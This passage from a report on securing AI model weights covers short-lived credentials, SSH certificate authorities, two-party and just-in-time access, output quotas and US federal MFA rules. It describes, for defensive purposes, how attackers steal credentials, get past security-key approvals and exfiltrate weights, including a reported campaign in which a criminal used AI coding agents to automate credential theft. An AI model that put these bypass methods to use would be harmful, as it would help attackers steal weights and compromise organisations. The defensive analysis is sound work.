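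The more serious problem, which session tokens share, is that an attacker who stays on the machine can steal each replacement credential. Someone who controls a training machine for 30 days has access for those 30 days, plus whatever time remains on the last credential. A short lifetime therefore limits the attacker's access only after the company has removed them from the machine.

A credential that expires after half an hour may still give an attacker enough time to copy model weights. Copying one terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A short lifetime protects large files only if something else, such as a cap on outgoing traffic, slows copying.

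### Credential theft run by AI agents

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents to build a credential theft operation there. Google's threat analysts found that the attacker set it up and compromised thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. The scans came from the victim's own addresses, so they looked like a legitimate company's traffic.

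The analysts considered the speed new, but not the techniques. They had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets without human help. This is little comfort to defenders of stored keys, because attackers can steal a key from an exposed file with old techniques.

CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes a larger campaign in November 2026 that stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. The security firm linked the compromised systems to more than 400 organisations. The attacker exploited React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. The flaw had been public for about a year. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November, which works out at roughly three or four credentials a minute.

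Replacing keys every 90 days would have barely protected a company against either campaign. Short-lived credentials would have helped more, but the React2Keys attacker collected those too. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the malicious code detected whether it was in a Kubernetes container or another cloud environment, then took service account tokens and temporary credentials for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. It also connected to victims' databases while still on the server.

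Arghire (2026) says in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* that the attacker tested and stockpiled valuable credentials. If those credentials were one-hour tokens, they would all have expired by the next day. Short lifetimes don't stop software that uses a token within seconds of stealing it, so the developer has to rely on narrow permissions and on storage that refuses requests from outside the cluster's network.

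The attacker also added an SSH key to compromised servers, and this key would still work after the owner fixed the flaw. Servers that accept only certificates ignore such a key, but an attacker with administrator rights could change that setting. Staff should therefore rebuild a compromised machine from a clean image instead of just repairing it.

These campaigns mostly gathered whatever they could find. Many of the stolen AI keys were probably customer API keys for paid services, which let a thief send questions to a model but not download its weights. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) found that criminals were harvesting keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers because they now use commercial models in their attacks.

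SiliconANGLE reports that extortionists stole proprietary models from technology, healthcare and media companies, but it does not say whether they used stolen keys to get in. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes credential-stealing programs built for the systems that AI developers use. In March and April 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one that could work with Kubernetes and break out of a container into the host machine. The group then switched to another designed for build pipelines.

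### A three-week training job

A job that runs for 21 days, for example, has to read its checkpoints whenever a machine fails. The simplest solution is a storage key valid for those 21 days. A thief who copies the key at a random moment can use it for 10.5 days on average, and if the run takes longer than planned, the job loses access before it finishes.

With a one-hour token that Kubernetes replaces every 48 minutes, the job uses about 630 tokens per machine over the three weeks. With 1,000 machines, the issuer handles about 21 renewals a minute, which is a light load. The training program has to read the new token from the file each time. Many programs read a credential only once, at the start, and a job that does this would fail after an hour.

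The job now depends on the issuer to renew its credentials. If the issuer goes down just before a renewal is due, the job has only 12 minutes of access left. Longer-lived credentials would give the job more time to wait out an outage, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen credential.

| Credential | Replaced every | Shortest outage that could interrupt access | Average time left when stolen |
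|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 8 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 21 days | Never | None, since the job needs no issuer | 10.5 days |

The developer can partly avoid this trade-off by designing the training job to keep running when it loses access to storage. The job's working copy of the weights is in the machines' memory, so calculation can continue. The job could save checkpoints to encrypted local disks and upload them once the issuer recovers. If a machine fails during the outage, however, part of the job may have to wait. With this design, one-hour tokens are practical even if the issuer is occasionally down for an afternoon. Running several copies of the issuer in different buildings makes such outages rarer.

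The token's permissions should cover only this run. The job needs to add checkpoints to its own folder and read them back, but not to delete old ones, list other folders or read finished models. A thief with the token would then get one model instead of all of them. That model may still be the company's most valuable, so the storage system should also accept the token only from the machines assigned to the run. Requiring a second person's approval makes sense when someone wants to copy finished weights, but it would not work for a job that restarts at night.

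The scheduler can tie credential renewal to the job. When the run ends or someone cancels it, the issuer stops renewing the job's credentials, and access ends within an hour without anyone having to remove it. The job should have its own identity and a team responsible for it, because a run that uses a researcher's personal credentials may stop if the researcher leaves the company.

### Protecting the certificate authority

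Anyone who steals a certificate authority's private key can issue a certificate for any name the servers accept. Miller points out that persuading the authority to sign an improper request has the same result. The draft suggests keeping the key in a separate signing service or a hardware module, or offline when it is not in use.

An SSH certificate authority that issues certificates all day can't keep its key offline. Web certificate authorities usually keep a root key offline and use it to certify a second key, which does the daily signing. Miller's SSH certificate format doesn't allow this because a certificate can't act as a certificate authority, so the key that servers trust has to sign every certificate itself. A hardware module prevents the key from being copied, but an intruder in the signing service could still request signatures. The service therefore needs fixed limits that its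 ordinary operators can't change, such as a maximum certificate lifetime of eight hours.

A developer can also use separate CAs for research machines and for the systems that store weights, so that an attacker who compromises one CA does not gain access to the systems that rely on the other. Facebook advises companies to track every certificate they issue. Comparing that record with the servers' logs can expose a forged certificate, just as a record of issued tokens would have exposed the tokens Storm-0558 forged. This works only if the attacker cannot alter the CA's record.

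### Revocation and emergency access

Servers can check a certificate without contacting another system, so by default they keep accepting it until it expires, even if the engineer who holds it has lost a laptop or left the company. Miller's draft defines no revocation mechanism and only recommends that SSH software have a way to block individual certificates, such as a list of serial numbers. The company has to deliver that list to every server, and a machine that was switched off may miss it. If delivery takes an hour, the list adds little for certificates that last an hour but is essential for those that last a week. Facebook suggests 24-hour certificates for companies with an automated CA. It describes replacing the whole CA as the last resort for anyone who does not know how to revoke a stolen certificate.

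An SSH session that is already open does not end when its certificate expires. According to Teleport, Netflix built its own SSH certificate authority, called BLESS, and set its certificates to expire after two minutes. That is long enough to log in, and the session then continues until the user logs out. To remove an intruder, staff therefore have to close open sessions as well as block new ones. With temporary cloud credentials, administrators often cannot cancel a single one and instead refuse all those issued to a role before a certain time. This also cuts off legitimate jobs until they renew their credentials.

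This independence from central systems also helps in an outage. Facebook worried that a failure of its login system would lock out the engineers who had to fix it, so its production servers used local accounts and checked certificates themselves. An engineer who already holds a valid certificate can still log in. But if certificates are short-lived, few people will still have a valid one several hours into an outage, and nobody can get a new one while the CA or identity provider is down.

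A company can prepare for a login system failure by keeping a second CA key in a hardware device, locked away like the administrators' emergency security key. The servers would accept its certificates only for a named emergency role and only from a console inside the data centre. Because the servers would need to trust this key at all times, someone who stole it could use it even when there was no emergency. The emergency role should therefore let staff repair the login system and restart machines, but not read checkpoints or use the keys that decrypt them.

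## Temporary and jointly approved access to stored weights

An account can keep its permissions for years, even though a certificate stolen from it may stop working after an hour. With standing access, once the company allows an employee to use the weights, the employee can use them at any time, including outside working hours and long after the project has ended. The storage system can't distinguish the employee from someone who has hijacked the account, so the hijacker can get the weights without anyone's approval.

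Just-in-time access replaces permanent permissions with temporary ones for each task. Companies often manage it with privileged access management software, which handles requests for powerful permissions and records how people use them. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, suggests that nobody have permanent access to a company's most sensitive data.

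OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes AccessManager, a tool that requires several people to approve access to storage containing weights and makes each grant expire. Anthropic has also adopted two-party authorisation. OpenAI has probably not finished moving away from standing access, since its job notice for an *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform* lists replacing "broad standing privilege" among the duties.

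### One request, from start to expiry

Suppose a researcher wants to run a safety test on one trained model. Products differ in the details, but a request might go like this:

1. The researcher names the model, the action and the time needed, and cites the project ticket that the work belongs to.
2. The access system checks that the researcher is eligible. The ticket must exist and be assigned to them, and the request must come from a company laptop.
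3. The researcher touches a security key. The system does not accept the morning's login as a substitute.
4. A second person sees the model, action, duration and reason, and approves with their own security key.
5. The access system gives the researcher's account a temporary role that can run tests on that model and do nothing else.
6. The server running the test asks the key management system for the decryption key. That system checks the grant and releases the key to the server.
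7. The log records the request, the approval, the key release and each use of the weights. Neither the researcher nor the approver can edit it.
8. After an hour the role expires, the key management system refuses further requests and the server closes any open session.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends keeping encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, and decrypting on demand. Such a module is too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights itself, so companies usually encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second, which never leaves the module. If an access grant is valid, the module decrypts the first key and sends it to the server.

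A program that has saved that key still has it after expiry. The server should therefore let the researcher start a test but not read the memory or install software.

### From 8,400 account-hours to 100

If 50 people have standing access to the weights, an attacker who compromises any of their accounts can reach the weights at any time. That is 8,400 account-hours of exposure a week (50 accounts × 168 hours). If each person instead takes two one-hour grants a week, exposure falls to 100 account-hours, a reduction of almost 99%.

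An attacker who hijacks an account at a random moment and tries only once to open the weights has about a 1% chance of finding a grant open. A more patient attacker would read the internal instructions and request a grant. If the system approves every request from an eligible account, it will approve the attacker's request along with the other 100 that week.

Most of the protection therefore comes from the fresh login and the second person.

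| Attacker | Grants expire | Fresh security key login as well | Second person's approval as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a copied session token | Requests a grant and gets it | Cannot complete the request | Cannot complete the request |
| Malware on the employee's laptop | Requests a grant and gets it | Waits for the employee to touch the key | Must also deceive the approver |
| The employee | Gets a grant | Gets a grant | Must also deceive or recruit the approver |

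At SL2 and above, RAND requires employees to repeat FIDO authentication for every sensitive interaction, or for any action they attempt more than a short time (such as 60 seconds) after the last one. The rule applies only when an action starts, so a download that begins in the 59th second could run to completion without another login.

Malware can get around the fresh login because most security keys have no screen. When the employee touches the key to approve a small test, the malware submits a different request instead. Barrett and colleagues describe a remedy they call three-factor authorisation, in which a locked-down phone shows the employee the actual request and asks for confirmation. They considered giving staff a second, more secure workstation, but found that two sets of machines were expensive and hard to maintain.

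The phone also helps with a weakness in two-party approval. In a large company, both parties usually work on the same type of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other. Barrett and colleagues point out that the phone doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request, so they recommend also requiring a colleague's approval.

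### Access without a copy

Someone with a fast connection can copy a one-terabyte model in less than an hour, so what an access grant permits matters at least as much as how long it lasts.

At SL3, RAND does not let even authorised users read the weights directly. They have to work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three designs:

- **Reviewed functions.** Researchers can send text to the model and get its answers, or use a few functions for further training that the security team has checked. The check has to be strict. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a thief can call it repeatedly until they have them all.
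- **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out very little data.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers can do anything with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

The second design depends on the size of the limit. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte of output per researcher per month. One thief would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests giving quotas to no more than about 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could copy the model in 20 months. RAND advises defenders to assume that a reduced copy a tenth of the size would be good enough, and copying that would take the same attacker two months.

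The company should therefore limit the total output as well as each person's share. RAND's example of a total limit is 1% of the weights a year, which would make the two-month theft take ten years. It would also prevent the 50 researchers from using their full quotas, which total 600 gigabytes a year.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND notes that many existing workflows need full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging or for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

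### How many people need access

The experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless the company aggressively reduces that number, for example to the low tens. Others said such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Every person authorised to access the weights is someone an attacker can hack, bribe or threaten. But a developer may have hundreds of researchers whose work depends on the model, and routing all access through a few people would slow them all down.

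Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance per year of becoming a threat, either because an attacker takes over their account and devices or because they decide to steal. Suppose also that honest approvers refuse every improper request. The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that the weights are exposed during the year, depending on the number of people and the approval rule.

| People with access | Standing access | Any colleague with access can approve | One of five separate approvers must agree |
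|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 3.1% |

The experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people have a strong case if that access is standing. With separate approvers, 100 people are safer than 20 with standing access, and cutting their number further reduces the risk much less. The last two columns understate the risk because they assume that compromises are independent, although one piece of malware could infect both the requester and the approver.

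RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run arbitrary code with limited output, up to 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. Setting a separate limit for each kind of access seems a sensible way to settle much of the dispute over how many people should have access, because people who need to experiment on a model rarely need to copy it. A limit in the low tens is reasonable for people who can make copies but needlessly strict for people who can only run tests.

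### Approvals given by habit

The 50 people in the example make 100 requests a week, or about 52,000 in ten years. If one attack occurs in that time, the approvers will see one false request among tens of thousands of genuine ones, and they will probably stop reading each request carefully.

If the five separate approvers accept half of all improper requests, the chance of exposure with 50 researchers rises from about 2% to 21%. The risk under standing access is 39%, so careless approval eliminates about half of the reduction in risk.

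Approvers may also notice a problem and approve the request anyway. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable refusing a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at their desk, and they write that the system is "of little value" if approvers have no real ability to refuse. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

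Approvers can judge a narrow request better than a broad one. "Join the administrators' group for an hour" could lead to almost anything. Google uses a program called Tool Proxy that asks for approval of a single command:

1. An engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may use this tool.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a different group.
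4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The engineer never logs in to the server, which refuses direct connections except in emergencies. The approver sees exactly what will happen, and the approval covers only that action. The proxy is an attractive target and a single point of failure, so Google runs several copies of it and executes each command with the engineer's permissions, which means the proxy needs no special privileges of its own.

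A company can measure how carefully its approvers review access requests by sending them fake ones. One fake request a week would add only 1% to their work, and approvers who expect an occasional test have a reason to keep reading each request.

### Collusion and control of the approval system

Two-party approval assumes that malicious collusion between people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. *CC Separation of Duties*, a Missouri Office of Administration standard for state agencies, states this assumption explicitly. It is plausible, but the standard gives no figures to support it. NIST's control on dual authorisation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. If the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest researcher can't send every request to a friend.

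An administrator of the approval system could gain access alone by adding a second account of their own to the list of approvers, or by briefly switching off the approval rule. RAND therefore requires that nobody be able to bypass multiparty authorisation, whether through a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly. Changes to the approval rules also need approval from two people, at least one of whom should come from outside the team that runs the system.

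At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. An attacker who has taken over several employees' laptops could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay gives the real employees a working day to notice it.

Separation of duties divides the remaining power between two teams, one that administers the storage system and one that administers the decryption keys. A rogue administrator on either team can then obtain the encrypted files or a key, but not both. The storage and key systems must not take their permissions from the same identity provider group.

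A third group should administer the logs. Under the NIST control on separation of duties, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, people who administer access should not also administer audits. A small developer may not have enough staff for three teams. The Missouri standard allows for this but calls for compensating measures, such as more auditing. In practice, that probably means an outside reviewer.

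### Emergency accounts

If the approval system is down or no approver is available, a small fault can become a long outage. Companies therefore keep an emergency route that bypasses the system, called "breakglass" after the glass over a fire alarm. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to the team responsible for keeping services running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. For some emergencies, Google's staff have to go to a physically guarded room.

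*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes when the two engineers' team at Google may use the route. An incident must require an immediate change that the normal tools cannot make, and the approval system must be unavailable. Another team then asks for an explanation. Beekley and Bird's team also practises the procedure, since people forget how to do things they rarely do.

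Emergency access can become routine when it is easier than normal access, as it has in some hospitals. Many hospitals let staff open a patient's record without prior permission by declaring a need. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital system's logs and found that staff did this too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures, possibly from the same logs, in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves this way, opening about half of 100,000 patient records.

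*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of hospital medicine cabinets, reports a similar habit among nurses, some of whom override the usual pharmacist check when nothing is urgent. The causes include queues and confusion about when an override is allowed.

An AI developer has fewer emergencies than a hospital, and hardly any of them require a person to have access to the weights. If the servers that answer customers' questions fail at night, the on-call engineer needs to restart them, but they can then load the weights themselves. The ordinary emergency account therefore doesn't need access to the weights.

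The developer can keep a separate sealed credential in a safe that takes two people to open, for the rare times staff must recover the weights or their keys. It replaces the credential after each use. At SL5, RAND rules this out because it bars any alternative way to retrieve the keys. The developer then accepts that it may permanently lose a copy of the weights if the hardware holding the keys fails.

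### Waiting, and work that cannot wait

If each of the 100 weekly requests takes ten minutes to approve, the researchers wait about 17 hours a week in total, or a tolerable 20 minutes each. Waiting 24 hours for every request would be too long, so RAND applies its delay only to changes in the access code. Interruptions may still set researchers back by more than the time spent waiting, because a researcher exploring an idea can't always predict which model they will need next.

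The best way to shorten waits for approval is to make access necessary less often. Beekley and Bird's team automates most changes, uses restricted tools for most of the rest, and requires a colleague to approve a command only when neither will do. Nobody on the team has standing access to its live systems. The team halved its use of manually approved commands in the year it began enforcing this policy. The equivalent for AI research is to turn the most common requests into reviewed functions that don't expose the weights.

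In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also treat productivity as a design requirement and call for data centre standards that companies can update as their work changes. Organisations tend to make exceptions to security rules that researchers find unbearable, as the hospitals did with theirs.

Automated jobs need the weights constantly and cannot touch a security key or wait for approval, so they use short-lived credentials. Two people instead approve each change to a job's code or settings, and the storage system releases the weights only to the approved version. Without this rule, an attacker could bypass the request process by adding a few lines to a program that already has access.

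These controls also prevent accidents, which offsets part of the burden they impose. Google estimates that its project to end direct human changes to live systems could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages it evaluated. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that forces all management changes to Google's data centre networks through one controlled layer. Over five years, the total duration of outages from such changes fell by 82%, after adjusting for network size.

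Both figures come from Google's own engineers, and neither measures theft. The network system also relies more on automatic limits and health checks than on human approval. There is no comparable published figure for how many thefts just-in-time access or two-party approval has prevented, and one would be hard to produce because a company rarely learns about an attacker who gave up.

### Reviewing the grants

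Temporary grants make the access log much easier to check. With standing access, any of the 50 people is allowed to open the weights at any time, so a theft can look like ordinary work. Once every use requires a grant, software can compare the log with the record of grants and raise an alarm whenever someone opens the weights without one.

Software can also check the stated reasons if they refer to an existing record, but not if they are free text such as "debugging". Google ties sensitive access to a ticket or case number, which lets a program confirm that the data an employee opened belongs to that case. At an AI developer, the program could check that the model in the grant is the one the project is working on.

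People still have to review what software can't judge. Barrett and colleagues divide this work between teammates and a central team. Teammates know what a colleague's job requires, so they can spot an odd request that looks normal to outsiders. The central team sees the whole company and can connect an unusual access grant in one department with a hijacked account in another. Barrett and colleagues also warn that audits, like approvals, can become a formality.

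The reviewers should also look at who is eligible to request access. Someone who has not used the weights for three months probably doesn't need to be on the list, and if they do need access after being removed, they only have to make one extra request.

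## The United States federal requirement for phishing-resistant authentication

In 2022, the White House told US federal agencies to move their staff to phishing-resistant logins. The requirement does not bind private AI laboratories, which can decide for themselves whether to require security keys, though it reaches some of them through contracts. It also gives an idea of how a binding rule on protecting model weights might work.

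### What agencies must do, and by when

President Biden's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) gave civilian agencies 180 days to adopt any kind of MFA, including a password with a texted code. Agencies had to report their progress every 60 days until they finished. An agency that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing but faced no other penalty under the order.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, raised the standard in January 2022 with its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (memorandum M-22-09). The strategy sets different rules for the government's own users and for the public.

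| Deadline | Requirement | Who must be able to use it, or must use it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2021 | MFA of any kind | Users of civilian agencies' systems |
| 26 January 2023 | A phishing-resistant option on public sites that support MFA | Members of the public, if they choose |
| 30 September 2024, the end of the 2024 fiscal year | Phishing-resistant MFA | Agency staff, contractors and partners |

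For routine access by staff, contractors and partners, agencies must stop supporting push notifications and one-time codes, including codes sent by text or voice call. An agency that offers security keys but keeps these older methods does not comply, since phishers could still exploit them. The public can still use the weaker methods because some people have limited access to up-to-date devices.

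OMB also addressed several ways attackers can bypass a strong login. Agencies must enforce MFA at the application, usually through single sign-on, and must not trust users more because they are on the internal network. They must consider at least one piece of information about the device before granting access. Account recovery must be rare and require substantial effort from an attacker, for example by requiring an in-person meeting or a live video call. Video calls have since become a less reliable way to verify identity, as shown in 2024 when deepfakes deceived an Arup employee.

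Another rule in the memorandum would suit model weights well. Agencies that encrypt stored data in the cloud must use key management tools that log attempts to access the data, and they must keep the log in a separate system. An intruder who takes over an application can still decrypt whatever the application can, but doing so leaves a record.

### Smart cards and FIDO2

Most federal employees already had a phishing-resistant credential when OMB issued the memorandum. Agencies generally issue staff and partners a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a smart card that logs them in with a client certificate. A 2019 OMB memorandum had made PIV the "primary" means of logging in to federal systems. For many systems, the quickest way to comply with the later memorandum was therefore to require the PIV card.

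PIV cards are awkward to use with phones, and some applications cannot accept their certificates. Agencies can put a related credential, called derived PIV, on another device, but the application still has to support it. WebAuthn already worked on nearly every major consumer device and a growing number of cloud services, so OMB allowed FIDO2 where PIV was impractical. It asked agencies to manage these credentials centrally wherever possible, to keep each one tied to an employee's official identity.

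The Department of Agriculture used FIDO for about 40,000 people, according to a 2024 CISA case study. They included seasonal workers who did not qualify for a card and laboratory staff whose cards would not survive decontamination.

### NIST's three assurance levels

Agencies take their technical definitions from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which sort logins into three authentication assurance levels (AALs).

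| Level | Proof of identity | Phishing resistance | Synchronised passkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, though NIST recommends offering MFA | Not required | Accepted |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The application must offer it and should encourage it | Accepted if properly configured |
| AAL3 | Two factors, with a key that cannot leave its hardware | Required | Not accepted |

NIST began allowing synchronised passkeys at AAL2 in April 2024, through a supplement to the previous edition of its guidelines. According to Authsignal's *NIST Supplementary Guidelines for Passkeys April 2024 Part 1*, the passkeys must be configured correctly to qualify. The 2025 edition incorporated the supplement's approach into the main guidelines.

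An application can meet AAL2 even if most of its users log in with a password and a texted code, as long as it also offers them a phishing-resistant method. A supplier that advertises AAL2 has therefore promised two-factor authentication, but customers still have to ask whether it has disabled the weaker methods. NIST repeats OMB's rule that federal staff, contractors and partners must use the phishing-resistant method.

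AAL2 is also fairly lenient after login. If a session times out from inactivity, NIST lets the application resume it with only a password or a fingerprint, provided the browser still has the session's secret. A thief with a copied session token and a phished password could meet both requirements. RAND's stricter SL2 benchmark requires FIDO authentication again for each sensitive interaction.

### How far agencies got

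Agencies had 32 months to meet OMB's main deadline. Federal News Network reported that they had to pay for the first two fiscal years from their existing budgets. Eric Mill, then an OMB official, told the outlet that the change was a "major architectural shift" that would take several years.

Some agencies started late, including the Department of the Interior. In August 2022, seven months after OMB's memorandum, the department's acting chief information officer told its bureaus to finish adopting phishing-resistant MFA by the end of the 2024 fiscal year (Hartley, 2022, *Implementation of Multi-Factor Authentication using Phishing-Resistant Credentials Directive*). The following January, the department's inspector general reported that it had not applied MFA consistently, including on 89% of its high-value systems. The inspectors had also cracked the passwords of about a fifth of its active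 accounts.

The audit describes Interior well before OMB's deadline, so it does not show whether the department eventually met that deadline. But the earlier deadline, for MFA of any kind, had passed 14 months before the audit was published. The audit also covers only one department, and the Agriculture example suggests that others made real progress with difficult groups of users.

OMB recognised that some powerful old systems are difficult or impossible to modernise quickly, so it accepted privileged access management software as a useful interim protection for them. The software can issue a temporary password for one session. OMB warned agencies against using it as a general substitute for MFA, because a temporary password is still a single factor.

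The rule also covers outside "partners", such as contractors, whose work requires a strong login, but each agency decides who belongs in that category. An agency with a narrow definition could report complete coverage while companies that send it sensitive information still log in with codes.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, President Biden issued an executive order that built on Executive Order 14028. The White House described China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to government and private networks. The order told civilian agencies to begin using commercial phishing-resistant standards such as WebAuthn, at least in pilot projects. President Trump removed that instruction in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306.

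The removal left M-22-09, a separate and older document, in force. Agencies still had to use phishing-resistant logins, but they lost a reason to extend FIDO2 to people who could manage with a PIV card. This makes little difference to security for most staff, since the card resists phishing at least as well, but it matters more for people for whom cards work poorly.

A further order in June 2026 concerned AI directly. According to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, national security agencies must prioritize defending federal systems, and developers of the most capable models can join a voluntary process to work with the government on security. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises clients in *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that companies will need careful controls if they share models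 this way. If a civilian agency kept a shared model on its own systems, M-22-09 would apply to the staff who logged in there.

### How the requirement reaches AI developers

A developer's employee who works on an agency's system as a contractor must use a phishing-resistant login for that system. The same employee can log in to the developer's own cluster with a texted code without breaching the memorandum.

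Companies that sell to the government have further obligations. Executive Order 14028 set out to standardise the security terms in federal contracts and to modernise FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for agencies. It also called for guidance on how software suppliers should protect the environments where they write and build their products. That guidance had to cover MFA "across the enterprise" and a way for suppliers to attest that they followed good practice. The order did not specify that this MFA be phishing-resistant, so it required less of suppliers than OMB later required of agencies.

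These routes only partly protect the weights. A government customer cares mainly about the service it buys and the data it puts there. If a developer serves agencies from a separate, approved environment, the stricter controls protect the copy of the weights in that environment. They may not protect copies on the research cluster, which a thief could steal instead.

Government guidance covers more of the developer's systems but has less force. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies in April 2024, recommends phishing-resistant MFA for access to information and services. It also advises organisations to watch for fraudulent login attempts and to be able to block a suspicious user immediately. No developer has to follow this advice. NIST's guidelines are similarly limited, since Temoshok, Choong and colleagues wrote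 them for government systems and did not intend them to constrain standards elsewhere.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

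The controls concern what models can do and how they behave. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised that their tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise covers attacks by a model, whereas authentication helps protect the company that holds the model from being attacked.

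*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies set in December. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Neither the published commitments nor the four layers of the accord mention authentication or the protection of weights.

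The standards could still include them, and an auditor might reasonably ask who can change or copy the model being monitored. But the companies have not promised to cover this, and nobody could force them to. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments.

### A binding rule on weights, or the developer's choice

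A developer whose model weights are stolen suffers only part of the harm. If criminals use the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer the rest, so the developer has less reason to spend money on prevention than the public would like. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, makes this argument about AI risks in general and concludes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete will reduce those risks.

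A rule on logins would also be easier to check than most rules about AI. An auditor can try to log in to a test account with a password and a texted code, and the company fails the check if the login succeeds. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL2, so regulators would not have to settle a technical dispute before writing the rule.

The main argument for leaving the method to developers is that official rules can remain in force after the knowledge behind them is outdated. For example, federal agencies long required special characters and regular changes in passwords. When OMB ordered them to stop in 2022, it wrote that these requirements had "long been known" to produce weaker passwords. A rule that named a particular signature algorithm could become outdated even faster, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

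A rule can also lead organizations to focus on what auditors test. OMB's MFA requirement covers how people log in, but the programs that train and run a model read its weights far more often than people do. A developer that spent its security budget on meeting the requirement could neglect the service accounts those programs use.

The risk that a rule will become outdated is more a reason to write it carefully than to have no rule. OMB required a property, resistance to phishing, and accepted two quite different technologies that have it. A rule for AI developers could likewise require a phishing-resistant login for anyone who can read the weights or change who can read them, and forbid weaker methods for those accounts, including during account recovery. The leading companies are probably close to this already, so they would need to change little.

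The case for a uniform rule is much weaker at SL3, because the experts disagree about how many people should have access and whether output limits are workable. Disclosure fits better there. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the method. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

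An industry body could also set the login rule. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, may let developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could update the rule faster than Congress, and its members would know which controls researchers can tolerate. But because they would be setting the standard for themselves, outsiders would need to see the test results.

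Whoever writes the rule will have to enforce it more strictly than the government did in 2021, when an agency that missed a deadline only had to explain why in writing.

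## What AI developers have adopted and what outsiders can check

Without a binding rule, AI developers decide for themselves how to protect their weights, and outsiders depend largely on what the companies publish. Hackers are already targeting people who work on AI to get their logins.

### Hackers posing as AI insiders

In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at a US think tank received an email that seemed to come from a senior Anthropic employee and asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. The sender was a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

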